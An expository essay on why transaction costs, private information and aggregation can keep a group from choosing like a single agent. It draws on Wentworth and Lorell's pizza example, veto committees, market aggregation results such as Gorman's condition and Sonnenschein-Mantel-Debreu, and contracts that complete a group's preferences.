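# How transaction costs and private information keep a group from acting as one agent

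## What it means for a group to act as one agent

Economists often describe households, firms, committees and markets as though each were one person with one set of aims. They say, for example, that a household wants a bigger kitchen or that a firm wants profit. This description sometimes fits, but sometimes a group reverses its choice for no reason an outsider can find, or passes up an exchange that every member would have welcomed. One explanation from the economics of bargaining is that a group will end up choosing like a single agent if its members can freely make deals with one another, and falls short of that only when something gets in the way of those deals. Whether this explanation is right depends on what "choosing like a single agent" means, which can be made exact with an example of two people sharing one pizza.

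### Two diners and five toppings

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cast themselves as the diners, John and David. The two share a pizza with a single topping. Plain cheese is the default, and a few times in the evening someone offers to replace whatever pizza they have with a different one. If both prefer the new topping, they swap. If either does not, he vetoes the swap and they keep what they have. Each man has a score for each topping, higher for the ones he likes better:

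| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Five toppings make ten pairs. David and John both rank sausage highest and cheese lowest, so they agree on the seven pairs that include either one. They also agree on an eighth, pepperoni against mushroom, because each man scores pepperoni one point higher. They disagree on the last two pairs, since David prefers anchovy to both mushroom and pepperoni, while John prefers either one to anchovy. In those two cases, they keep whichever pizza they already have.

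A group has no mind of its own, so an observer has to infer its preferences from its behaviour. Economists do much the same with individuals. In the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, a person who chooses x when they could have chosen y reveals a preference for x. For the pizza pair, "the group prefers B to A" means that the group will accept B when it holds A. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but it prefers neither anchovy to pepperoni nor pepperoni to anchovy.

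A utility function gives each option a numerical score so that the chooser takes higher-scored options over lower-scored ones. The scores describe preferences the chooser already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this usage to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, whose utility functions reflect an ordering of preferences, whereas older writers had hoped to measure pleasure. David would cast the same vetoes if his scores were 0, 1, 2, 30 and 400. Each diner has a utility function, which is his column of the table. It is less obvious whether the two of them together have one.

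### Why a missing preference is not a tie

Whether a group acts as one agent depends on whether its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term, if for any two options the chooser either ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. They are transitive if, whenever the chooser ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, the chooser also ranks A at least as high as C. According to a theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, a utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the chooser's preferences over them are complete and transitive.

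The two men's actual preferences as a group are transitive. The group prefers sausage to pepperoni, pepperoni to mushroom, and sausage to mushroom. Its preferences could hardly fail to be transitive, because it prefers one option to another only when both men do, and each man's own ranking is transitive. But its preferences are incomplete, since it leaves two of the ten pairs of options unranked.

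No set of scores can represent the group's preferences if unranked pairs are treated as ties. The group doesn't rank anchovy against mushroom or against pepperoni, so anchovy would need the same score as each of them. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal scores, but the group swaps mushroom for pepperoni whenever it can.

A gap and a tie also lead to different behaviour. Wentworth (2019) points out in *Why Subagents?* that an indifferent agent will switch back and forth between two options so long as switching costs nothing, whereas an agent with a gap keeps whatever it has. A small bribe can therefore distinguish the two. An indifferent agent will take whichever topping comes with a coin. The pair will refuse the coin in both cases, because David blocks the switch to pepperoni and John blocks the switch to anchovy, as long as each man cares more about his topping than about the coin.

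Individuals may also have gaps in their preferences. Collins, in *Rationality*, gives the case of someone torn between two holiday destinations, whose indecision a coin toss would not settle, and adds that incompleteness makes choice impossible. That claim is too strong for a group with a default, since John and David still choose the pizza on the table. Each diner has a complete ranking, and the gap is where the two rankings disagree. It therefore doesn't raise the puzzle discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* of how one option could be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good.

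Some gaps in a group's preferences are harmless. If pepperoni and anchovy were the only toppings, the group would still not rank them, but one could give them equal scores without contradicting any of its preferences. Equal scores for unranked toppings stop working once mushroom is added. Wentworth and Lorell therefore single out strongly incomplete preferences, in which the chooser prefers B (here pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but does not rank a third option C (anchovy) against either.

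If there is no strongly incomplete triple, the chooser has a utility function. To prove this, put two options in the same class when the chooser does not rank them against each other. This sorting is consistent because there is no strongly incomplete triple. Now suppose y beats x, and x′ is in the same class as x. The chooser must rank y against x′, or else x, y and x′ would form a strongly incomplete triple. And y must beat x′, because if x′ beat y it would also beat x, and the two would not share a class. So whatever beats one member of a class beats all of them, which means the classes can be ranked, and numbering them from the lowest up gives each option's utility. The result requires slightly less than the textbook theorem, since the chooser may decline to switch between two options of equal utility, while the textbook agent would be willing to. Wentworth and Lorell think this difference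 has no practical importance, because any agent that needs a small inducement to trade will behave the same way.

### Two standards of efficiency

A strongly incomplete group loses nothing by the standard of weak efficiency, which requires that no sequence of offers can drain resources from the group. To drain resources from John and David, a swindler would have to lead them through swaps back to a topping they once held and collect a fee along the way. But they accept a swap only if it leaves both of them better off after any fee. Any series of accepted swaps therefore leaves both men better off than when they started, so it can't return them to the same topping with less money.

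A strongly efficient system is weakly efficient and also never passes up a sure gain. Suppose the pair holds mushroom and a vendor will make two offers, first anchovy in exchange for mushroom, then pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. John vetoes the first because it would take him from 2 points to 1, so they have no anchovy to trade when the second offer comes. If they did have anchovy, David would veto the second offer, which would take him from 3 points to 2. They therefore keep mushroom, which gives David 1 point and John 2. Accepting both offers would have left them with pepperoni, which gives David 2 points and John 3, so vetoing individual swaps to protect their own interests leaves each of them a point worse off.

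The example depends on the vendor wanting a particular topping in return. In the original game, the pair can trade whatever pizza they have for the one offered, so they would still have the mushroom when offered pepperoni, and they would accept. In that game they lose only on average over many possible evenings, and they can recover the loss by signing a contract before the first offer.

It also depends on the veto rule. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, blamed the rule's shortsightedness rather than incomplete preferences themselves. A group that foresaw both offers could refuse to settle for mushroom when it could get pepperoni, take both swaps, and still have no ranking of anchovy against pepperoni. Wentworth replied that a group seldom knows in advance which offers it will get. Both points seem right, and they narrow the claim. The pair under its veto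 rule is weakly but not strongly efficient, and either reliable foresight or a prior agreement would fix this.

### Degrees of agent-likeness

On eight of the ten pairs, John and David choose pizza just as one person with consistent tastes would. If sausage were always on offer, the other two pairs would never matter. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a person with a clear favourite among five objects has no need to rank the other four.) It would be odd to say flatly either that John and David are an agent or that they are not. The essay *Notes on Compositional Agency*, which draws on the biologist Michael Levin, recognises no strict line between agents and non-agents and suggests grading systems on a scale. Economists who test whether real households' purchases are consistent also treat consistency as a matter of degree. A group is therefore agent-like to the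 extent that it behaves as if it were choosing by one consistent ranking of outcomes, and there are at least three ways to express that extent.

One is to count utility functions. Wentworth showed that a committee whose members must all consent can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member, or sub-agent, has one utility function, and the committee moves from A to B only if no member loses by it. The count is the size of the smallest committee that reproduces the preferences, which mathematicians call their order dimension. A single agent scores 1. The pizza pair scores 2, because one function leads to the contradiction above and the two columns of the table are enough. The count depends on how members disagree, not on how many there are. If a third diner joins whose order, from worst to best, is cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, sausage, the group still scores 2. She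 agrees with David and John wherever they agree with each other, so her veto never blocks a change they would both accept.

That number doesn't measure how much is at stake. Two diners who forgo a slightly better pizza and two shareholders who forgo a merger worth millions can both score 2. A second measure is therefore the joint gain lost, which is the difference between what the members got and what they could all have had instead. In the vendor example, David and John each lose one point. Their points are not in the same unit, so they can't be meaningfully added, but amounts of money can. If David would have paid $1 to have pepperoni instead of mushroom and John would have paid $2, the pair has lost $3. The loss depends on the offers a group receives as well as on the group itself, so a pair that never meets the wrong sequence of offers loses nothing.

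The third measure is how far the choices depend on the starting point. If the pair starts with cheese and is offered anchovy, then pepperoni, it takes the anchovy and keeps it. If the same offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with pepperoni. One person with a strict ranking would finish with the same topping both times. The topping the pair already holds decides the outcome in two of the ten pairs of toppings. Wentworth's own example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia.

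These measures can give different results. With only pepperoni and anchovy on the menu, a single utility function that scores them equally is enough to describe the pair's choices, and the pair loses no joint gain, yet which pizza it eats depends entirely on which one it started with. Of the three measures, only lost gain gives the members themselves a reason to change how they choose, so arguments about bargaining rely mostly on it.

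### The thesis

If the members of a group could bargain freely, they would reach agreements that made the group choose as one agent would. Whatever prevents those agreements therefore explains how far a real group falls short of this.

The argument has the same form as one by the economist Ronald Coase. Vendrov and Stowers, who say they have no formal training in economics, state Coase's theorem roughly as follows: if transaction costs are low enough, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. They conclude that any inefficiency we observe must be due to high transaction costs. Friedman explains the reasoning behind the theorem in *Postscript to Coase*, using a buyer and a seller. If there are no transaction costs, it is in the interest of both to agree to any change that yields a net gain they can divide.

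Coase's conclusion is about outcomes, though, while the thesis is about agency, which is a stronger condition. Suppose John and David hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Keeping the anchovy is Pareto-efficient, since the swap would hurt David. If they hold pepperoni and someone offers anchovy, keeping the pepperoni is Pareto-efficient too. But a single agent would not make both refusals. The thesis therefore also needs the members to make a side contract, which is a bargain over whole policies for answering offers, made before the offers arrive.

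The thesis also risks becoming true by definition. If every obstacle to agreement counts as a "transaction cost", no group's shortfall can have any other cause. The thesis has content only if one can identify the obstacles separately from the failures they are meant to explain. Wentworth and Lorell leave the matter open, saying only that a group might stay inefficient through "some kind of bargaining breakdown".

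Three kinds of obstacle, or internal friction, each have their own literature. Transaction costs are what members must spend to find one another, negotiate terms, and write and enforce an agreement, a list similar to the one given by the British research agency ARIA (2026). Private information is anything one member knows and the others cannot check, such as how much John really dislikes anchovy. Aggregation is the combining of members' preferences, judgments or beliefs into a single set for the group. It becomes a friction when the rule used produces an inconsistent set even though each member is consistent.

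## Why a market of rational traders may have no single utility function

The two diners could not be swindled, yet they had no joint utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth claimed the same of financial markets, the standard example of an efficient system. Nobody can take a market's money by leading it through a cycle of trades, but the offers that its traders will jointly accept depend on how wealth is divided among them, which an outsider cannot see from prices alone.

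A market can be treated as a single chooser that accepts or refuses an outsider's offers to swap some of one good for some of another. The traders may divide the gains and losses however they like, including by trading with each other. The market accepts an offer if some division leaves no trader worse off, and otherwise refuses, so each trader holds a veto, as David and John did. The market is safe from draining only once its traders have exhausted the gains from trading with one another. Until then, an outsider could arrange the missing trades and keep part of the gain.

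### How many vetoes it takes

Wentworth shows that a veto committee can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. For example, a group choosing among plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and a pizza with both toppings might prefer any topping to none, and both toppings to either one, but not rank pepperoni against mushroom. A complete ranking that respects these preferences has to fill the gap arbitrarily. One such ranking, from worst to best, is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Another is cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both. Wentworth calls the scores from such a ranking a "weak" utility function, because they match the group's preference wherever it has one and add one where it has none. If two committee members each hold one of these rankings, they agree on everything except pepperoni against mushroom, where each blocks the other. The committee then has exactly the group's preferences,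 including the gap.

The same method works for any finite set of options. If the group does not rank A against B, one can extend its preferences to a complete ranking with A above B, or to one with B above A, without creating a cycle. A committee whose members hold enough of these complete rankings will disagree about every pair the group leaves unranked and agree about all the others. The smallest number of rankings needed is called the order dimension of the group's preferences.

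Adding a third topping raises the number of members needed to three. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy make eight possible pizzas. Suppose the group prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. Three members are enough if each cares about a different topping. The group refuses to swap pepperoni alone for mushroom and anchovy together, so some member must prefer pepperoni alone. By the same reasoning, some member must prefer mushroom alone to pepperoni and anchovy, and some member must prefer anchovy alone to pepperoni and mushroom. No member can hold two of these preferences. For example, someone who held the first two would prefer pepperoni alone to mushroom and anchovy, that pair to mushroom alone, mushroom alone to pepperoni and anchovy, and that pair to pepperoni alone, which would put pepperoni above itself.

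Wentworth warns that a committee may need infinitely many members when there are infinitely many options, as there are in a market where quantities can vary continuously. But the market's traders already form a committee that reproduces its preferences over who owns what, so the order dimension of those preferences is at most the number of traders. The construction covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that a version with uncertainty would give a committee whose members each maximise expected utility, and he called the proof a wide-open problem.

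### Hidden state

A system is path-dependent if its choices depend on how it reached its present position. The usual cause is hidden state, an internal variable that changes with the system's choices and that an observer does not see. Wentworth gives the example of a traveller who ranks New York and Boston one way after Washington and the other way after Philadelphia. These preferences seem inconsistent, but Wentworth removes the inconsistency by counting New York as two options, one for each way of getting there. The traveller has no preference between the two because no journey leads from one to the other. With the options separated, the preferences no longer depend on the path, and a committee can reproduce them.

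In a market, the hidden state is the division of wealth among traders. Traders will not voluntarily switch from one division to another, because anyone who would lose from the switch would refuse. The market therefore has no preference between two divisions of the same total wealth, and the existing division remains.

### Peppers and mushrooms

Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, recreated a debate with Wentworth and illustrated this idea with a numerical example. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m and Bob's is log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m. Since log₁₀₀ of a number is half its log₁₀, Alice weights peppers twice as heavily as mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse.

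Suppose the price is 3 peppers per mushroom. An extra pepper adds to Alice's utility in proportion to 1/p, and an extra mushroom in proportion to 1/(2m), so a mushroom is worth p/(2m) peppers to her. She stops trading when that equals 3, which means she holds 6 peppers for every mushroom. A mushroom is worth 2p/m peppers to Bob, so he stops at 1.5 peppers per mushroom. (A slip in differentiating the logarithms led Soares to give Alice's ratio to Bob and Bob's to Alice. With the right ratios, both versions of his market refuse the trade he has them consider, 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. A larger offer restores the contrast.)

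Now compare a market in which Alice owns nearly everything with one in which Bob does, and offer each of them 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms:

| | Alice owns nearly everything | Bob owns nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Peppers held | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Mushrooms held | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Price of a mushroom, in peppers | 3 | 3 |
| Fewest peppers acceptable for 10,000 mushrooms | about 49,700 | 90,000 |
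| Response to 60,000 peppers | accepts | refuses |

Alice stays equally well off if p√m stays the same. Giving up half her mushrooms divides √m by √2, so she needs √2 times as many peppers, or about 169,700. For Bob, m√p must stay the same. If he gives up half his mushrooms, √p has to double, so he needs four times as many peppers, or 120,000. The price is the same in both markets, but they respond differently to the same offer.

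This contrast doesn't rule out a utility function over total holdings, because the totals differ too. The first market has four times as many peppers as the second, and a single person might well accept the offer in one position and refuse it in the other. Suppose instead that Bob owned the 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. He would want another 360,000 peppers for half his mushrooms, so the market would refuse an offer that it accepts when Alice owns the same goods. It couldn't do that if it had a utility function over totals. But an outsider could now tell the two cases apart, because the price would be 12 peppers per mushroom with Bob as the owner and 3 with Alice.

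Someone who knows only a market's price and total holdings may be unable to predict which trades its members will accept. A third kind of trader, Carol, gives both goods equal weight, so her utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m. In one market, she owns everything, 20,000 of each good. In another, Alice has 13,333 peppers and 6,667 mushrooms, and Bob has 6,667 peppers and 13,333 mushrooms. The totals are the same, and in both markets a mushroom is worth one pepper. Suppose an outsider offers each market 21,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Carol accepts, because she needs only 20,000 peppers to be as well off as before. Alice and Bob refuse, because however they shared the goods, they would need at least about 22,700 peppers for both to be as well off as before.

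Soares notes that his example assumes unequal wealth from the start, and that he had not built one in which the difference arises along the way. A jump in price can produce such a difference. Suppose Alice starts with 20 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and Bob with 10 peppers and 20 mushrooms, at a price of one pepper per mushroom. If the outside price jumps to 4, Alice's holdings are worth 60 peppers and Bob's are worth 90. If the price goes to 2 first, and both rebalance before it reaches 4, their holdings end up worth about 53 and 83 peppers. Alice has 40 per cent of the wealth in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. This small difference comes entirely from the path, since the price starts and finishes at the same level in both cases.

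### Gorman's condition

Economists often replace all the consumers in an economy with a representative agent, a single imaginary consumer who maximises utility and whose choices match those of the whole market. In 1953 W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is distributed. His condition concerns Engel curves, which show how much of a good someone buys at each level of income when prices are fixed. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state it, Engel curves must be straight lines with the same slope for everyone.

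Moving money from one person to another leaves total demand unchanged only if the person who gains buys exactly as much more of each good as the person who loses gives up. Suppose Alice spends two-thirds of any income on peppers and Bob spends one-third, so their Engel curves are straight lines with different slopes. Moving $30 from Alice to Bob cuts her spending on peppers by $20 and raises his by $10. The market's spending on peppers therefore falls by $10, although tastes and total income are unchanged.

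Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, gives the algebra. Let v be the highest utility a household can reach at prices p with income y. Gorman's condition holds if household i's utility can take the form

vᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) yᵢ.

The term aᵢ may differ between households, but b, the value of an extra unit of income, must be the same function of prices for all of them. The households' utilities then add up to the sum of the aᵢ terms plus b(p) times total income, which is the utility function of a single representative household with everyone's income. Acemoglu notes that redistribution never affects demand if and only if preferences have this form. Such preferences also make the representative household a sound guide to welfare, since any allocation that maximises its utility is Pareto-efficient.

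Few populations meet the condition for having a single utility function. According to *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018), either utility must be quasi-linear in income, so that extra income doesn't change how much people want of the other goods, or everyone must have the same tastes and divide spending in the same proportions at every income.

Weaker conditions are enough if the representative has to match demand only for some divisions of income. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions the case in which tastes differ, each person divides spending in the same proportions at every income, and everyone's share of total income stays fixed as prices change. If Alice and Bob always have equal incomes, they jointly spend half their money on each good, as Carol would. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences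 and the Representative Consumer*, allowed both different tastes and curved Engel curves by letting the representative's income depend on the whole distribution of incomes. If that income must equal the average, the Engel curves must again be straight lines.

But a representative agent can buy what the group's members buy and still have different preferences from theirs. For example, Carol would take the 21,000 peppers that Alice and Bob refuse. Kirman reports a more extreme case, which Michael Jerison constructed in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of total income, and a representative agent makes the same purchases as the two of them combined. The representative prefers the first of two situations, but both people prefer the second.

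A representative agent can also stop matching the group when circumstances change. Kirman cites a model by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how far investors can buy shares with borrowed money. Introducing such a rule affects only some investors. One could build a representative for the market before the rule and another for the market after it, but the two would differ, so the first would wrongly predict the rule's effect.

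Jackson and Yariv set a stricter test. The representative's utility from the average allocation must equal the weighted average of the members' utilities, and the representative's utility function must belong to the same family as theirs. When each person consumes their own share, only functions that are linear in the quantities pass, so logarithmic functions like Alice's and Bob's fail. This is consistent with Carol matching their purchases at equal incomes, which is a much easier test.

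### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu result

Gorman's condition describes when a market behaves like one consumer. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how much a market's behavior can differ from one consumer's. They studied an exchange economy, in which a finite number of people start with some of every good, nobody produces anything, and everyone takes prices as given. Each person has standard preferences, wanting more of every good and preferring mixtures to extremes. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want to have minus the amount they already have.

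Any such person's excess demand has three properties. It changes continuously with prices. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell (Walras's law). It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged. The sum of everyone's excess demand also has these properties.

Debreu proved that total excess demand need not have any properties beyond these three. As Kirman states the theorem, for any function of prices with the three properties and any minimum price, however small, there is a group of consumers with textbook preferences whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum. The construction needs at least as many consumers as goods.

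The weak axiom of revealed preference is one property that can disappear. It rules out choosing x when y was available and then y when x was available, but a market of consumers who each obey it can still do this. Kirman adds that Mantel obtained the same result in 1976 even for consumers who all divide their spending in fixed proportions whatever their income. This result is consistent with the case in which Alice and Bob always have equal incomes. People's incomes in an exchange economy come from the goods they hold, so their shares of total income change with prices instead of staying equal.

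The theorem shows how some economy could behave, not how erratic real markets are. Acemoglu attributes the result partly to very strong income effects, and adds that approximately realistic preferences, together with limits on the distribution of income, rule out arbitrary demand. An income effect is a change in what people buy because a price change has made them richer or poorer. When the price of mushrooms rises, Bob gains more than Alice because he holds more of them, and he spends his gain differently than she would.

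In the standard theory, changes in wealth don't alter what firms want, since firms care only about profit. Acemoglu shows that competitive firms with conventional technologies always add up to a single representative firm, provided that no firm's production directly affects another's. Having many members with different capacities therefore doesn't by itself prevent a group from acting as one agent. Consumers are harder to combine because gains and losses of wealth change what each of them wants.

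A market that breaks the weak axiom can still be efficient, because Acemoglu proves that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient under standard assumptions. This supports Wentworth's claim that being efficient is different from having a single utility function. But the economists' theorems do not quite establish his version of the claim. They concern what people buy at given prices, while he asks which offers a group with vetoes would accept, and Carol's case shows that the answers to these questions can differ.

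### Preferences over who gets what

In the dialogue, Soares replies that Wentworth has described the market's options too coarsely. If traders each have preferences over goods, the agent they form would most naturally have preferences over how goods are assigned to people, not over total goods. "Alice gains 60,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 60,000 peppers" are different outcomes, and an agent can value them differently without being inconsistent. On this view, the hidden state is a part of the outcome that the observer left out.

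Soares's answer to the pepper market is good, and Wentworth took the same step when he counted New York twice. But if we count every history as a separate outcome, almost any behaviour will fit some utility function, so it means very little to claim that a group has one. Soares draws far fewer distinctions than that. There is also an independent reason to include who owns the peppers, because it matters to Alice and Bob themselves.

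The market's preferences can still be incomplete even when outcomes specify who gets what. In the dialogue, Wentworth's side describes two offers. Under one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Under the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have had the same goods as before. She could then have given him a pepper, leaving each of them with one more than they started with. The market is therefore not strongly efficient, and the order dimension of its preferences is greater than 1.

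Soares answers that Alice and Bob would accept both offers and make the transfer, an argument that later led Wentworth to withdraw his general claim that groups of agents do not form agents. Besides the wider outcomes, this answer assumes that the traders can pay one another outside the market and can rely on being paid. Redescribing the outcomes explains why the market's responses vary with ownership, but only an agreement between Alice and Bob would recover the lost peppers.

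### Gaps without a committee

An agent can have incomplete preferences without being a committee. A shopper who has never tasted anchovy may decline to swap either pepperoni or mushroom for it because she doesn't know whether she would like it. A computer program may leave two options unranked because comparing them would take too long. Neither case requires two parties with opposed aims, though a committee whose members can each veto a swap could make the same choices.

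Wentworth's construction proves that such a chooser can be described as a committee, but not that the chooser is made of one, so facts about committees do not automatically apply. Alice and Bob can fill the gap in their joint preferences by paying each other, because there are two of them and each has something the other wants. The shopper has nobody to pay and needs a slice of anchovy pizza instead.

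## The argument that free contracting makes a group one agent

Unlike the shopper, Alice and Bob can compensate each other. Each would veto one of Soares's two offers if it came alone, but if they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than before.

Soares adds a case in which Alice and Bob can gain from an agreement even though they aren't allowed to trade with or pay each other. They will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse happens. If they wait for the offer before deciding, whoever stands to lose a dollar vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain about $500,000.

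In Wentworth's earlier account of markets, traders could exchange goods but could not sign contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that a group with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a contract that benefits every member, and that the members stop finding them only when the group has a utility function.

### A contract for the pizza pair

Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers in an evening, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings, which makes 125 equally likely sequences. Under vetoes, the pair ends with sausage in 61 of them, because both men accept sausage whenever it comes. They end with mushroom in the 13 sequences where mushroom is the first topping other than cheese and neither pepperoni nor sausage comes later.

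Now suppose they sign a contract before the first offer. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy. In return, David accepts a 7/9 chance of losing his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, settled by a single random draw at the start of the evening. The table shows how many sequences end with each topping. It also shows each man's average score, assuming the scores measure how much he likes each topping and not just how he ranks them.

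| | Vetoes | Only John waives | Both waive | Contract (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| David's expected score | 3.024 | 3.128 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected score | 3.024 | 2.960 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

John's waiver adds 7 sequences that end with anchovy. David's waiver changes 9 anchovy endings to pepperoni. If David waives with probability 7/9, his waiver removes 7 anchovy endings on average, so the chance of anchovy stays at 0.168. The chance of mushroom falls from 0.104 to 0.056, and the chance of pepperoni rises from 0.232 to 0.280. The contract therefore moves 0.048 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man values pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so each has an expected gain of 0.048 points.

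The contract with the random draw helps anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, whatever their other scores are. Both men also gain if they simply waive their vetoes, but David's gain from that deal depends on how strongly he likes anchovy. If his scores were 0, 1, 2, 30 and 400, which put the toppings in the same order, he would lose 0.4 points on average, because the deal makes anchovy slightly less likely. With the draw, he would still gain 0.048 points on average.

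The simpler deal can also fail when some toppings are scarce. Suppose cheese and mushroom each make up 10% of the offers, sausage 20%, and anchovy and pepperoni 30% each. John can rarely let a mushroom pizza become an anchovy one, while David can often give up anchovy. If both always waive their vetoes, David's expected score falls from 3.162 to 3.084. If David instead waives with probability 11/45, anchovy is as likely as it was under vetoes, and each man gains 0.024.

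### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell use the same method for any strongly incomplete triple, in which a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The group adopts a preference for C over A with one probability, and for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Both start at 1. If C is then rarer than it was originally, the group lowers the second probability until C is as common as before. If C is more common, the group lowers the first instead. Because the frequency of C changes continuously, some setting restores it exactly, and the group then gets B more often and A less often.

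A group with such a triple therefore has a reason to sign a contract, and to keep improving it until no triple is left. At that point the group has a utility function. John and David get there in one step. If the draw requires David to waive his veto, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it does not, the pair still leaves pepperoni and anchovy unranked but now prefers both to mushroom, so a utility function can give the two equal scores.

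The two men bargain over which utility function they end up with. If John always waives, both do better than under vetoes as long as David waives with a probability between 4/9 and 1. David wants a lower probability than John does, and they can't settle this by maximising the sum of their scores, because doubling one man's scores would change the answer without changing his preferences. Soares suggests relying on a shared idea of fairness, such as giving each person a result halfway between his best and worst acceptable deals. Here that rule gives a probability of 13/18, whatever units the two men use for their scores.

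A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* worried that a randomised contract secures the gain only some of the time. If John and David hold mushroom and the next offers are anchovy and then pepperoni, they reach pepperoni with probability 7/9 and otherwise stop at anchovy. John is worse off when they stop there, but David likes anchovy more than pepperoni, so they have not passed up something both wanted. The worry is stronger when John's waiver is the one left to chance and a vendor will accept only a particular topping in exchange. The pair might then keep mushroom when two swaps would have brought them pepperoni. Wentworth replied that this contract need not be the best one. As long as it beats the vetoes, the vetoes are not stable, and the members may find something better.

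### What the argument assumes

The argument requires agreements to be free, binding and unrestricted in form. Members must also know one another's valuations, share beliefs about which offers are coming, and finish bargaining without a breakdown.

The pizza contract is worth little, so even a small cost of signing would prevent it. If replacing mushroom with pepperoni is worth $1 to David and $2 to John, the contract is worth 4.8 cents an evening to David and 9.6 cents to John.

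If the agreement weren't binding, each man would sometimes want to back out. If the draw lets David keep his veto, John expects 2.960 for the evening, less than the 3.024 he would get by going back to vetoes. If the draw goes the other way, David will regret his promise whenever they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Soares thinks sufficiently capable agents would keep such agreements even without enforcement. Wentworth was willing to accept this as an ideal, but he doubted that it describes existing markets, let alone a body's organs competing for energy.

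Restrictions on the form of a contract matter most in cases like the one with scarce mushrooms. If John and David are not allowed to use a random draw, David will refuse to give up his veto entirely, and John will have to compensate him in another way, such as with cash.

The 7/9 draw requires the two men to know each other's rankings, though not the sizes of the scores, and either man could misstate his ranking to get a better deal. They also need to agree on how often each topping will come up. Wentworth and Lorell note that if they disagree, there may be no probability that both find attractive, although they could then bet on their disagreement. Because many contracts would benefit both men, each may hold out for the one he likes best until the evening is over.

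The example also treats foresight oddly. John and David think about the whole evening when they sign the contract, but afterwards they judge each swap only by the pizza in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and think it fits cases in which a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets the preferences in advance and the agent then acts on them without looking ahead.

If the members do look ahead during the evening, they must value each topping partly for what they can trade it for. Suppose vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones. Mushroom is then worth more to both men than its score. This extra value shrinks as the evening runs out, and shrinks further if they learn that few vegetarians are around. No fixed ranking of toppings is right for the whole evening, so the contract has to specify a policy for what the pair will accept at each time,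 given what they have learned.

### Complete markets and fixed weights

Economics has a closely related result about markets, and *Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". A market is complete if people can trade a claim on every contingency, such as a promise to deliver a pepper if it rains in June.

In 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium, besides being Pareto-efficient, maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the utility they would get from one more dollar. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Negishi's paper, points out that this gives the greatest weight to the people with the least need. A rich person gets little utility from another dollar, so the market gives that person's utility more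 weight, but this doesn't show that the outcome is fair.

Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function*, explain why these weights stay fixed over time. Everyone faces the same price for a claim on each contingency, and each person shifts spending between contingencies until no further shift would help. The ratio between any two people's marginal utilities is therefore the same in every period and contingency, so one set of weights describes the market throughout.

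George Constantinides used this in 1982 to split the market's problem into two. For any total quantity of goods X, divide the goods so as to maximise the weighted sum of utilities, and call the result

V(X, λ) = max Σ λᵢUᵢ(Xᵢ), subject to Σ Xᵢ = X.

Here λᵢ is person i's weight and Uᵢ(Xᵢ) is the utility they get from their share. V is then the utility function of a single imagined consumer, who chooses the totals over time. Group utility is also a weighted sum in a well-known theorem by John Harsanyi.

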